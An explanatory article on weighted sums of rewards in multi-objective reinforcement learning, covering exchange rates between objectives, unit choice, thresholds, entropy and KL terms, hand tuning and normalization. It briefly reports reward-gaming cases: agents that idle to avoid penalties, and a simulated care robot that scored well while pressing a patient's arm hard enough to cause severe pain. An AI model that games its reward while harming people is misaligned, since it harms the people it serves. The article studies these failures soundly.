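# Weighted sums of objectives in different units in multi-objective reinforcement learning

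## What does a weighted sum of objectives in different units assume?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In most of its algorithms, the agent receives a single number as its reward after each action. But many tasks have several objectives. A dam operator wants electricity, irrigation water and a low risk of floods, and the owner of a delivery robot wants it to deliver many parcels using little energy. Multi-objective reinforcement learning is the study of such tasks. The usual practice is to multiply each objective's reward by a number, called its weight, add up the products and train the agent on the total.

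A weighted sum of parcels and kilowatt-hours assumes that a kilowatt-hour is worth a fixed number of parcels. Choosing the weights sets that number, even when the person choosing them isn't thinking about it.

### The model and the weighted sum

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state (for the robot, its position, its battery charge and the parcels still on board) and takes an action, such as turning left or dropping off a parcel. A transition function gives the probability of every possible next state, and a reward function gives the reward for the move. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy picks its action at random according to these probabilities.

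The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects. In tasks without a fixed end, later rewards usually count for less, and the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Episodic tasks, which end after some number of steps, can use a plain sum. Because outcomes can be random, the value of a policy is its expected return, the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows it.

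*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) defines a multi-objective Markov decision process as this same model, except that the reward function returns a list of numbers, the reward vector, with one entry for each objective. The value of a policy is then also a list, the value vector **V**, which holds the expected return on each objective.

When each policy's value is a single number, any two policies are either equally good or one is better. Value vectors can't always be ranked this way, because one policy may do better on parcels and worse on energy. A weaker comparison is still possible, in which a policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that no available policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the value vectors of all such policies form the Pareto front.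 Choosing among these policies requires further information about how much each objective matters.

Linear scalarization supplies that information as a list of weights **w**, and replaces the value vector by the single number w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ. In the definition of Roijers and colleagues, each weight specifies how much one unit of value on its objective contributes to the total; by convention the weights are positive and sum to 1. The method owes much of its appeal to a piece of algebra. Expectations and sums are both linear, so

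**w** · E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + …] = E[**w** · **r**₁ + γ(**w** · **r**₂) + …].

Weighting each objective's total reward and adding the results gives the same number as weighting the rewards at each step and then summing over time. If the weights are known, an engineer can therefore combine the reward vector into one number at every step and use any standard algorithm, so learning with several objectives is no harder than learning with one. A theorem about single-reward processes also applies, which guarantees that at least one of the best policies is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

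### Four routes and an exchange rate

Suppose the delivery robot has four fixed routes. Route A delivers 40 parcels and uses 10 kWh of energy, B delivers 30 and uses 6, C delivers 20 and uses 5, and D delivers 10 and uses 1. Energy use is a negative reward, so the value vector of route A is (40, −10). Each route that delivers more parcels also uses more energy, so none dominates another and all four are Pareto-optimal.

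Each route now gets a score equal to its parcels minus λ times its energy. The subtraction only makes sense if λ is in parcels per kilowatt-hour. λ is therefore an exchange rate, the number of parcels that offset one kilowatt-hour in the score. An engineer who instead uses two weights, one on parcels and one on energy, still chooses an exchange rate. The first weight is in points per parcel and the second in points per kilowatt-hour, so the second divided by the first is in parcels per kilowatt-hour.

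The route with the highest score depends on λ, the number of parcels a kilowatt-hour counts for. Going from D to B uses 5 kWh more and adds 20 parcels, or 4 parcels per extra kilowatt-hour, so B scores higher than D when λ is below 4. Going from B to A uses another 4 kWh and adds 10 parcels, or 2.5 per extra kilowatt-hour, so A scores higher than B when λ is below 2.5. A therefore has the highest score when λ is below 2.5, B when it is between 2.5 and 4, and D when it is above 4. Route C is Pareto-optimal but doesn't have the highest score at any λ. At λ = 3, for example, the scores are 10 for A, 12 for B, 5 for C and 7 for D.

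A weighted sum of energy and parcels has one exchange rate, so the tenth kilowatt-hour counts as much as the first. An owner whose battery holds only 8 kWh, or who has promised a customer at least 25 parcels, does not value energy and parcels this way. The weighted sum assumes that such changes in the exchange rate are absent or small enough to ignore.

### Equal weights in three units

People who have no particular view about the exchange rate often set every weight to 1, but the four routes show why this choice isn't neutral. In the table below, the weights on parcels and energy are both always 1, and only the unit of energy changes. One kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, or 1,000 watt-hours.

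| Route | Parcels | Energy in kWh | Score with kWh | Score with megajoules | Score with watt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 30 | 4 | −9,960 |
| B | 30 | 6 | 24 | 8.4 | −5,970 |
| C | 20 | 5 | 15 | 2 | −4,980 |
| D | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6.4 | −990 |
| Best route | | | A | B | D |

With a weight of 1 on energy, the choice of unit changes the result even though the streets, the robot and the routes stay the same. If energy is measured in kilowatt-hours, a kilowatt-hour is worth 1 parcel, which selects A. In megajoules, a kilowatt-hour is worth 3.6 parcels, which selects B. In watt-hours, it is worth 1,000 parcels, and the robot should hardly leave the depot.

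This happens because multiplying objective i's reward by a constant c changes its term in the sum to wᵢ(c rᵢ), which equals (c wᵢ)rᵢ. Rescaling a reward is therefore the same as rescaling its weight, and an algorithm that sees only the total can't tell which was changed. Current work takes this for granted. For example, *CorrGRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models with several rewards, absorbs any fixed weights into the rewards in its formal set-up. In the table, dividing the energy weight by 3.6 offsets the switch from kilowatt-hours to megajoules, so route A wins again.

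The convention that weights sum to 1 gives no protection either. With energy in kilowatt-hours, route B wins when the energy weight lies between about 0.71 and 0.80. With megajoules the range is about 0.41 to 0.53, and with watt-hours it runs from about 0.0025 to 0.0040. A weight of one half is a large concession to energy in one unit and a small one in another. (Dividing each reward by its range or its standard deviation makes the choice of meter irrelevant, but it too multiplies the weight, by a factor taken from the data.)

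### Multiplying everything, and adding a constant

If an engineer multiplies all the weights by the same positive constant, every policy's total is multiplied by that constant and the ranking of policies doesn't change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists positive scaling among the changes to a reward function that preserve the set of optimal policies. For the robot, weights of 1 and 3 select the same route as weights of 10 and 30, because the exchange rate is 3 parcels per kilowatt-hour in both cases. The engineer therefore has one exchange rate to choose when there are two objectives, and n − 1 when there are n.

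Adding a constant c to the reward at each step can change which policy is best if a policy can influence how long the episode lasts. If every episode has the same number of steps, H, the constant adds cH to every policy's total and leaves their ranking unchanged. The ranking is also unchanged in a process that never ends, since with discounting every policy gains c/(1 − γ). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states the exact condition: the constant is harmless if, from each state, all possible continuations have the same length, and episodic tasks often violate this.

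In the four-route example with λ = 3, B wins with 12 points, against 10 for A and 7 for D. Suppose routes A, B, C and D last 8, 6, 4 and 2 hours, and the robot receives its reward once an hour. If the engineer adds 2 points to each hourly reward, A rises to 26, B to 24 and D to 11, so A wins. If the engineer instead subtracts 2 points, A falls to −6, B to 0 and D to 3, so D wins. The constant acts as a weight on a third objective, the duration of the route, which nobody meant to introduce.

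A change of unit can add such a constant unnoticed. Converting parcels or kilowatt-hours to another unit only multiplies the quantity, because zero is the same in both units. Celsius and kelvin have different zeros, so converting between them also adds a constant. If an engineer penalizes the robot at each step for its battery temperature, switching from degrees Celsius to kelvins lowers the reward by a further 273.15 times the weight at every step, which gives the robot a strong incentive to finish early.

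The same problem arises when designers learn a reward from people's comparisons of behaviour instead of writing it by hand. Comparisons may not determine the constant added to the reward, and according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), the value training happens to settle on can change whether ending the episode is desirable. One remedy in that paper is to treat a finished episode as looping forever in a final state with a reward of zero. Every episode then has the same infinite length, and zero is defined as the reward for having stopped.

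### Units that convert and rates that nobody has agreed

So far the problem has been how to avoid accidentally changing an existing exchange rate between objectives. Careful bookkeeping solves that problem completely, but it doesn't help decide what the rate should be. People often treat these as a single problem of "different units", but either can occur without the other.

In some cases, market prices set the rate. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mining company whose policies yield different quantities of several minerals. All are measured in kilos, but adding them up would be foolish because a kilo of one may be worth far more than a kilo of another. The price per kilo supplies the weight. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, conclude that a weighted sum is typically right when every objective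 is a quantity of goods to buy or sell on an open market. The delivery robot might be such a case. If a parcel earned 2 euros and electricity cost 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, λ would be 0.15 and route A would win easily; electricity would have to cost more than 5 euros per kilowatt-hour before B overtook it. This calculation is sound only if the owner cares about energy solely because of the electricity bill. An owner who worries about emissions or battery wear needs a different weight, and there may be no market price to set it.

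The sharpest dispute in the Nile basin is between objectives that are easy to put in the same units. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) models four dams from which an agent releases water every month for 20 years. The reward vector has four entries: Egypt's irrigation deficit, Sudan's irrigation deficit, the reliability of the water level at Egypt's High Aswan Dam, and the electricity from Ethiopia's Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam. The two deficits are quantities of the same kind, so an engineer could add them with equal weights, which would mean that water missing in Egypt counts as much as water missing in Sudan. Whether the two governments would accept this, or a rate that takes account of population or harvests, is a political question, and negotiations over the river have stalled. The paper compares algorithms that return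 many policies with different trade-offs, which leaves the choice among them to others.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Pareto Frontier Approximation Supplementary Material* (2014) defines two rewards for a reservoir. One is the negative of the amount by which the lake rises above a flood threshold of 50, and the other is the negative of the shortfall in the water supply against a demand of 50. Although the two rewards are similar in size, adding them without weights would assume that a lake one unit too high is exactly as bad as a supply one unit too low. Residents of the shore and farmers downstream would probably disagree with each other about that.

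In wind farm control, the rate of exchange between objectives can come from a technical convenience. A turbine slows the air behind it, and turning it slightly away from the wind can steer this wake past its neighbours. The farm may then produce more power, but the misaligned rotor is under more mechanical stress and wears out sooner. Hayes and colleagues report that engineers often combine power and stress in a weighted sum, with weights based on the operators' expertise, although the link between control actions, stress and future costs remains an open problem. In the *WFCRL* benchmark (Bizon Monroc, Bušić and colleagues, 2025), each turbine's agent receives the farm's power reward minus α times a penalty for stress. The software scales the penalty down to roughly the magnitude of the power reward, and α is 1 by default. A user who keeps this default accepts a rate of exchange between power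 and wear that comes from the scaling factor. There is little reason to expect the same rate in both of the benchmark's simulators, since one estimates stress from the bending of the blades and the other from turbulence and uneven wind speeds across the rotor.

In *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) instead train turbines to produce as much power as possible while keeping the increase in fatigue load, relative to a baseline controller, under a cap of 10, 20 or 30 per cent. A percentage does not depend on the unit of load, so this removes the problem of units, but somebody still has to choose the cap.

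*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the reward functions in 19 earlier publications on self-driving cars. Knox and colleagues point out that even one objective, obeying the law, has penalties in several units with no obvious conversion between them, including fines, hours lost to the police and the courts, and perhaps time in prison. All eight teams that described how they chose their weights had tuned the reward function by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. The resulting exchange rates between objectives were sometimes hard to defend. For nine of the reward functions, Knox and colleagues could calculate the return for a car that stays parked and for a car that crashes halfway to its destination, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

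They suggest expressing every objective in money, so that the amounts add up without weights. Some outcomes have an official dollar figure. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life, which converts small reductions in the risk of death into dollars, at $11.6 million. At that rate, a measure that lowers one person's risk of dying by one in a million is worth $11.60. The figure is an exchange rate like λ, but a public body has published it and is accountable for it. Hayes and colleagues complain that engineers ordinarily make this decision by guessing at the preferences of the people responsible, such as the government in the case of a reservoir, and at how the agent will respond to the numbers. Whether every pair of objectives has a correct rate is a question about value as much as about engineering.

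### Weighted sums in the training of language models

The difficulty is an old one in robotics and control. The introduction to *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) describes choosing a scalarization as tricky for practitioners because objectives often come in different units or scales. Weighted sums have since become routine in training large language models, where developers reward correct answers and, increasingly, other qualities at the same time. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists correctness, format, fluency, safety and user preference, and treats the need to balance such "incommensurable objectives", which have no common unit of measurement, as the default for general-purpose models. In one of its examples, the developers of the language model Kimi k1.5 added a reward for answer length to the original reward, with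 an explicit weight.

Much of this training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, each answer gets a reward, and training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. In the standard approach to several objectives, as *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes it, developers first combine each answer's rewards into one weighted sum. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from that sum and divides by the group's standard deviation. Doubling all the weights doubles both the difference and the standard deviation, so the training signal doesn't change. Subtracting the average also removes any constant added equally to every answer's reward. The ratios between the weights still affect the signal, so the exchange rates between objectives remain.

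Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *GDPO* that existing work with several rewards generally adds them up and applies GRPO to the sum. In one of their experiments, a model learns to call outside software tools. The format reward is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 if it does not. The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3, depending on how well the model's tool calls match the right ones in tool name, parameter names and parameter contents. Neither reward has a physical unit, but the designers chose a scale for each, and in a plain sum those scales act as weights. Correct format is worth 1 point, while the difference between the worst and best tool calls is worth 6. If the designers had graded format from 0 to 10, a well-formatted answer with a useless tool call would have beaten a badly formatted one with a perfect call.

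## How does learned behavior change when the weights change?

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot raises λ, the number of parcels that count as much as one kilowatt-hour, in small steps and retrains the robot after each one. If training always finds the best policy, most steps don't change the robot's behavior, and a few make it take a different route. In practice, training often fails to find the best policy, and then the learned behavior also depends on how the agent explores and on the overall size of the rewards.

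### Thresholds in the exact optimum

Each route's score is a straight line in λ: 40 − 10λ for A, 30 − 6λ for B, 20 − 5λ for C and 10 − λ for D. The best achievable score at a given λ is the value of the highest line there. It starts at 40 and falls by 10 points per unit of λ until λ = 2.5, by 6 per unit until λ = 4, and by 1 per unit after that. This makes the best score a piecewise linear function of λ. It is also convex, because its slope only increases from left to right (here from −10 to −6 to −1). The size of the slope is the energy use of the best route.

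Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in a Markov decision process with any number of objectives, the optimal value from every state is a convex, piecewise-linear function of the weights. The value of any fixed policy is w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …, where Vᵢ is the policy's value on objective i, so it is linear in the weights. A process with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, and for any weights at least one of them is optimal. The optimal value is therefore the maximum of finitely many linear functions, which is convex and piecewise linear.

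Behavior stays the same along each straight piece and changes at the corners. Raising λ from 2.6 to 3.9 leaves the robot on route B. Raising it from 3.9 to 4.1 moves the robot to D, which cuts energy from 6 kWh to 1 and deliveries from 30 parcels to 10. At exactly λ = 4, both routes score 6 points, so the weighted sum doesn't determine which one the robot takes, even though the choice would matter to the owner. Park and colleagues discuss a more extreme tie, with three actions that give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. With equal weights the first two actions tie, and the slightest change in the weights can switch the agent from one to the other.

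The ranges between thresholds can differ greatly in width. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Nguyen, 2018) uses a small version of a standard test problem called Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine searches for treasure and loses a point for every move. It can fetch a treasure worth 1 in three moves or one worth 100 in seven. (Like route C, a third option is not optimal under any weights.) If the weights are w on treasure and 1 − w on time, fetching the distant treasure is optimal when w exceeds 4/103, or about 0.039. A designer who tries w = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 will train nine agents for the same optimal policy and miss the other one.

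An engineer can't count on a weight having a proportional effect, either. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a power station whose average output doesn't double when someone doubles the weight on power. For the robot, doubling λ from 1.2 to 2.4 changes nothing, while doubling it from 3 to 6 cuts energy use to a sixth. With a continuous range of policies instead of four, behavior can change gradually instead of jumping, but the change still need not be proportional. Suppose the robot could spend any amount of energy E and deliver 10√E parcels. Its best choice would be E = 25/λ², so doubling λ would halve the deliveries and cut energy use to a quarter.

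### Raising one weight alone

The direction of the change is easier to predict than its size. Let **V** be the value vector of an optimal policy under weights **w**, and **V′** that of an optimal policy after the engineer raises wᵢ by some δ > 0 and leaves the other weights alone. Each policy does at least as well as the other under its own weights:

**w** · **V** ≥ **w** · **V′**

**w** · **V′** + δV′ᵢ ≥ **w** · **V** + δVᵢ

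Adding the two lines and cancelling the common terms leaves V′ᵢ ≥ Vᵢ. Raising one weight alone therefore never lowers the optimal policy's value on that objective. With two objectives, the first line also implies that the other objective can't improve. With three or more, any one of the others can improve or get worse, and raising two weights at once may worsen one of those two objectives.

Recent experiments on robots fit this result. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) took one policy trained without an energy penalty and continued its training in five separate runs, with energy weights of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the same training budget. The mean energy for climbing one step fell steadily, from 740 joules at weight 0 to 658 at weight 4 and 505 at weight 8. The comparison included only episodes with the same number of steps climbed,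 since a robot that climbs less would otherwise look efficient. The robot also became less reliable, but most of that loss came at small weights, and reliability then held steady until the penalty grew large. The physical robot used a weight of 4 and cleared both steps of its test course in 8 of 10 trials.

*LoComposition* (2026) describes a similar sweep for a four-legged robot with a penalty on mechanical power. Higher weights reduced the energy the robot needed to cover a given distance, and also how much energy it would spend on difficult terrain. It learned to walk at every weight in the range. *MAPL* (2026) trains walking robots from separate preferences about velocity, stability and smoothness. Large weights on velocity or on stability led to similar final returns even when their values differed considerably. The paper concludes that getting the order of influence right matters more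 than the exact values, as expected if the optimum stays fixed over wide ranges of weights.

The proof also provides a check on training. If an objective gets worse as its own weight rises, either training has missed an optimum or the engineer is measuring something other than what the reward measures. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), in which an AI agent ran many rounds of experiments on a four-legged robot's reward, contains such a case. Higher weights on following the commanded speed increased the total reward but made the robot follow the command less accurately. The total was a poor guide because a larger weight increases it even if the robot's behavior stays the same. Penalties for instability improved speed tracking up to a weight of −10 and ruined it at −12. That reversal is consistent with the proof, since tracking and stability are different objectives,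 but a reversal within such a narrow range could also come from training itself.

### Agents that do nothing

An agent can avoid penalties on effort, energy or risk by staying still, and sometimes that is the best policy under the weights. In another experiment, Nguyen trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring, on the mountain car problem. A car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up the right-hand slope, so it must first reverse up the left-hand one to gather speed. It loses a point on one objective for each time step, on another for each backward acceleration and on the third for each forward acceleration. An episode ends when the car reaches the goal or after 100 steps.

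Nguyen tested six weightings of time, backward acceleration and forward acceleration. Three put all the weight on one objective, and the other three split it equally between two. In the three settings where time had no weight, the agent could settle into never accelerating. Nguyen attributes this to a time weight that was too low. When the time weight is zero, a car that never accelerates incurs no penalty, so training had found an optimal policy.

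A positive time weight penalizes idling. Suppose episodes last at most 100 steps, a successful climb takes 50 steps with the engine always on, both acceleration weights are equal, and there is no discounting. The total penalty for idling is 100 times the time weight, while the penalty for climbing is 50 times the sum of the time weight and the acceleration weight. The climb is better only if the acceleration weight is smaller than the time weight. With a limit of 200 steps, the climb would be better as long as the acceleration weight was less than three times the time weight. A time limit chosen to save computation can therefore move the threshold.

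A learner may also get stuck on idling when climbing would be better. Until the car first reaches the goal, every episode lasts 100 steps and gets the same time penalty, so accelerating only lowers the agent's score. If the agent stops exploring before its first success, it settles on doing nothing. Idling is then a local optimum, because small changes to the policy lower the score even though a very different policy would raise it.

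Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained more than 500 policies, most of them for a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The reward is a weighted sum of a bonus for completing the task, a penalty for the fingertip's distance from the target and a penalty for effort. In one task, the arm has to press whichever of four buttons matches the color on a display. With the bonus alone, agents learned to press only one button reliably. This was a failure to learn rather than the optimum, because the reward didn't penalize pressing the others. With the bonus and an effort penalty, the arm didn't move. The distance penalty gives the agent feedback before its first success, and combining it with the bonus led to nearly perfect success rates under most versions of the effort penalty.

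Selder and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. Without an effort penalty, every bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 led to 100 per cent success, although training took about 24 million steps at a weight of 100 and 12 million at a weight of 8. The effort weight had a narrower workable range. Success tended to fall from a weight of about 2 upwards, depending on how the researchers measured effort. Above 10, agents trained with three of the four effort measures failed the task or pressed only the nearest button. In a second task, where the finger follows a moving target and earns the bonus at every moment of contact, a bonus weight of 8 did worse than weights of 1 or less. The researchers conclude that designers don't need to find one special set of weights, as long as the effort term doesn't outweigh the distance term.

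That conclusion comes from arm movements with three reward terms, and behavior in some other tasks depends more on the weights. *SENSEI* (2025) trains a simulated robot to explore a desk using two rewards, one for situations that a vision-language model finds interesting and one for gaining information. Tests of six fixed pairs of weights showed that the robot's behavior was very sensitive to them. With larger weights on the first reward, the robot interacted mostly with the drawer, the buttons and one flat block.

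An agent trained with a large effort weight may stand still because stillness is optimal or because training got stuck, and a weight sweep alone doesn't show which. An engineer can check by scoring a successful policy from a lower-weight run under the higher weight. If that policy beats the idle one, training has failed. If it doesn't, the weight is too high for the behavior the engineer wants, and longer training won't help.

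Designers of legged robots often treat the problem by adding another term to the reward. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that a robot learning from scratch tends to halt in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling, and that the reward for following the commanded speed is not enough to get it moving again. The shape of such rewards makes the problem worse. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), also on legged robots, gives a typical formula, w · exp(−error²/σ²), with σ = 0.5 and w = 1.5. If the command is 1 metre per second, a robot at full speed earns 1.5 points per step and a stationary one earns about 0.03. Speeding up from rest to 0.2 metres per second adds less than a tenth of a point, so the robot gains little from its first attempts to move. *Light-Loco-Parkour* adds a bonus whenever the robot's forward speed is within a band around the command.

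*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses a similar band for a humanoid robot. Without it, when the joints' mechanical work was penalized, the robot either moved on one leg, far from the commanded speed, or walked but used much more energy per unit of distance. *Adaptive Undulatory Locomotion of Snake-like Robots in Dynamic Viscous Environments* (2026) uses a weight of 10 for speed, −0.005 for work and −0.002 for joint velocity, so that the penalties don't dominate early in training, when the robot is still slow, and bring it to a standstill. It also gradually lowers the speed weight during training.

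These weights determine which policy is best and also help the learner find a good one. A weight of −0.005 on work, chosen to get a snake robot moving, is a poor estimate of how much the work matters. *ECO* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, argues that energy weights are hard to tune because they have no clear physical meaning. In *Bridging the Gap*, the weights for one group of four-legged robots range from −2 for vertical speed to −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for joint acceleration, probably mostly because the quantities differ so much in size.

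Too small a penalty also causes problems. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot with a reward for forward speed alone, in more than ten runs of 500 episodes each. The robot tilted by more than 30 degrees, and its estimated probability of breaking its limits was 0.85, significantly higher than with a fixed penalty. The paper's method changes the weights as the robot walks, depending on how far its body tilts.

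### Entropy and KL terms

Many algorithms keep the agent exploring by rewarding it for acting partly at random. They measure randomness by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each choice. For the four routes, entropy is 0 if the robot always takes the same one and log 4, or about 1.39, if it takes each equally often. The agent maximizes its weighted score plus α times the entropy. Park and colleagues derive the optimal policy for this case. For a single choice among routes, the optimal policy picks each one with probability proportional to exp(score/α).

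At λ = 3 and α = 1, the robot takes route B 87.5 per cent of the time. If the engineer divides every reward by 10, for instance by counting parcels in tens and energy in units of 10 kWh, the exchange rate is still 3 parcels per kilowatt-hour, but the robot takes B only 34 per cent of the time.

The last two columns of the table show the effect of a different term, which developers often use to keep a language model close to its starting version. The term penalizes the model by β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the current and starting versions, which measures how much their probability distributions differ. The best policy then picks each option with probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β). In the table, β = 1, and the robot's starting policy takes D 70 per cent of the time and each other route 10 per cent.

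| Route | Score at λ = 3 | Entropy term | Entropy term, rewards ÷ 10 | KL term | KL term, rewards ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11.8% | 28.0% | 11.4% | 12.5% |
| B | 12 | 87.5% | 34.2% | 84.5% | 15.2% |
| C | 5 | 0.1% | 17.0% | 0.1% | 7.6% |
| D | 7 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 4.0% | 64.7% |

Multiplying all weights by the same constant doesn't change how policies rank by weighted score, but it does change the learned behavior when there is an entropy or KL term. With the entropy term, the average score, measured in the original points, drops from 11.7 to 9.2, which is less than the robot would earn by always taking route A. With the KL term and the smaller rewards, the robot mostly keeps its old habit of taking D. This happens because α and β set how many points a unit of entropy or divergence is worth, so dividing the rewards by 10 has the same effect as multiplying α or β by 10. An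 engineer with two objectives and an entropy term therefore has to choose both the ratio between the objectives' weights and the size of those weights relative to α.

Entropy also smooths the thresholds. The robot chooses A and B in the ratio exp((10 − 4λ)/α). With α = 1, moving λ from 2.4 to 2.6 only changes this ratio from about 1.5 to about 0.67. With α = 0.1, the same move changes it from about 55 to about 0.02, close to the jump in the exact optimum. The proof about raising one weight still works, because we can treat entropy as another objective with a fixed weight.

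Some algorithms adjust α during training to keep the entropy near a target. The overall size of the rewards then matters much less, but someone has to choose the target. GRPO, described in the previous section, divides each answer's score by its group's standard deviation. If developers add a KL penalty to GRPO, this division removes the scores' common scale before the penalty applies.

A similar interaction can arise after training. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) studies steering a trained robot policy towards a preference, such as a requested route, while it runs. The size of each adjustment depends on both the weight and a step size. A weight of 1 worked best at a step size of 8, but the success rate fell to 55.6 per cent at a step size of 32. A weight of 0.1 still performed well at the largest step size but did worse at the smallest. At large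 weights the success rate recovered because the robot had stopped following the preference and was behaving like the original policy.

### Tuning weights by hand

Because thresholds, failed exploration and reward scale all affect the learned behavior at once, designers rarely work out weights in advance. They pick some, train an agent, check its behavior and try again. Hayes and colleagues call this process semi-blind because designers stop at the first acceptable policy and never see most of the alternatives. Hayes and colleagues also compare two studies, from 2012 and 2013, of an agent that controls the piston in a wet clutch and should engage the clutch quickly and smoothly. The 2012 study used a single reward that covered both aims implicitly, and got acceptable results. The 2013 study tried several ways of combining the two objectives, with various settings, and some of the resulting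 policies were better than the 2012 ones.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They also tested how well reward functions chosen this way carry over to other training set-ups. In their grid world, an agent has to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger. When they changed the discount factor, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 would mean identical order). Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11.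 One reward function kept the agent fed for roughly 5,000 to 20,000 steps of training with a discount factor of 0.99, and for 87,000 to 102,000 steps with 0.8.

The evidence comes from one small grid world, and the count covers all of training, so a reward that only slows learning scores badly. Even so, weights that work with one algorithm and discount factor may not work with another, which makes incomplete reporting a problem. Knox and colleagues found that only one of ten papers on self-driving cars fully specified its reward function, discount factor, rules for ending an episode and time step length.

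Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning design a reward for the same task. Of these, 53 per cent ended up with a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. Most chose the numbers by rating how good each situation was. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for the reverse and −1 for both. The best policy under these numbers is to drink forever, although their order looks reasonable. An agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 at every step, but if it walks to the food it risks becoming thirsty on the way. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with some standard algorithm than the one they submitted.

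Tuning is no easier with more weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, so that the reward would agree with an expert's choices between pairs of video clips. All of them could see each clip's total reward, and six also saw a score for how well their weights matched the expert's choices overall. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time for the six people with the score and 20 per cent for the five without it. The standard error in the smaller group was also 20 points, which is what one complete success and four complete failures would give, so this group's average is a poor guide to a typical participant. People without the score adjusted their weights 50 times on average, and those with it 44 times.

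Even when the search is automated, something still has to decide which terms go into the sum. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains an agent on it and revises the function based on the result. Most of the rewards are weighted sums. Later rounds mostly adjust the coefficients and bring diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to the lack of larger changes. In one round on a button-pressing task, the language model wrote eight reward functions, and the agents trained on them had success rates from 0 to 89 per cent. Some policies behaved badly despite high benchmark scores. A simulated care robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

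## Does normalizing the rewards remove the problem of units?

Designers who tune weights by hand spend part of their effort compensating for differences in units. Many therefore normalize the rewards first, dividing each objective's reward by a measure of its usual size, such as its range or standard deviation, before applying the weights.

Normalizing cancels the units, but it also sets a new exchange rate. Suppose an engineer divides parcels by a yardstick s₁ and energy by a yardstick s₂, then gives them weights w₁ and w₂. The score is w₁ · parcels/s₁ − w₂ · energy/s₂, so in the original units

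λ = (w₂/w₁) × (s₁/s₂).

If the engineer switches from kilowatt-hours to megajoules, the energy figures and s₂ both grow by a factor of 3.6, and the score stays the same. With equal weights, however, λ equals s₁/s₂, which depends on the data used to set s₁ and s₂.

### Ranges and standard deviations

Across the robot's four routes, parcels run from 10 to 40, a range of 30, and energy runs from 1 to 10 kWh, a range of 9. Equal weights after dividing by the range therefore imply λ = 30/9, or 3.33 parcels per kilowatt-hour, and route B wins. A common variant gives each objective its position between the worst and best known values, so that 30 parcels become (30 − 10)/(40 − 10) = 0.67. This subtracts the same amount from every route, so λ is still 3.33 and B still wins. (If the engineer subtracts at every step instead of once per route, the subtraction adds a constant to each step's reward, which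 favors short or long routes.)

Now add a fifth route, E, which delivers 5 parcels and uses 30 kWh. Every other route beats it on both objectives, so the robot should never take it. But E widens the range of parcels to 35 and the range of energy to 29 kWh. λ falls to 35/29, or about 1.21, and the robot switches from B to A.

| Yardstick, with equal weights | λ, four routes | Best route | λ, with route E | Best route |
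|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 3.33 | B | 1.21 | A |
| Standard deviation | 3.49 | B | 1.25 | A |
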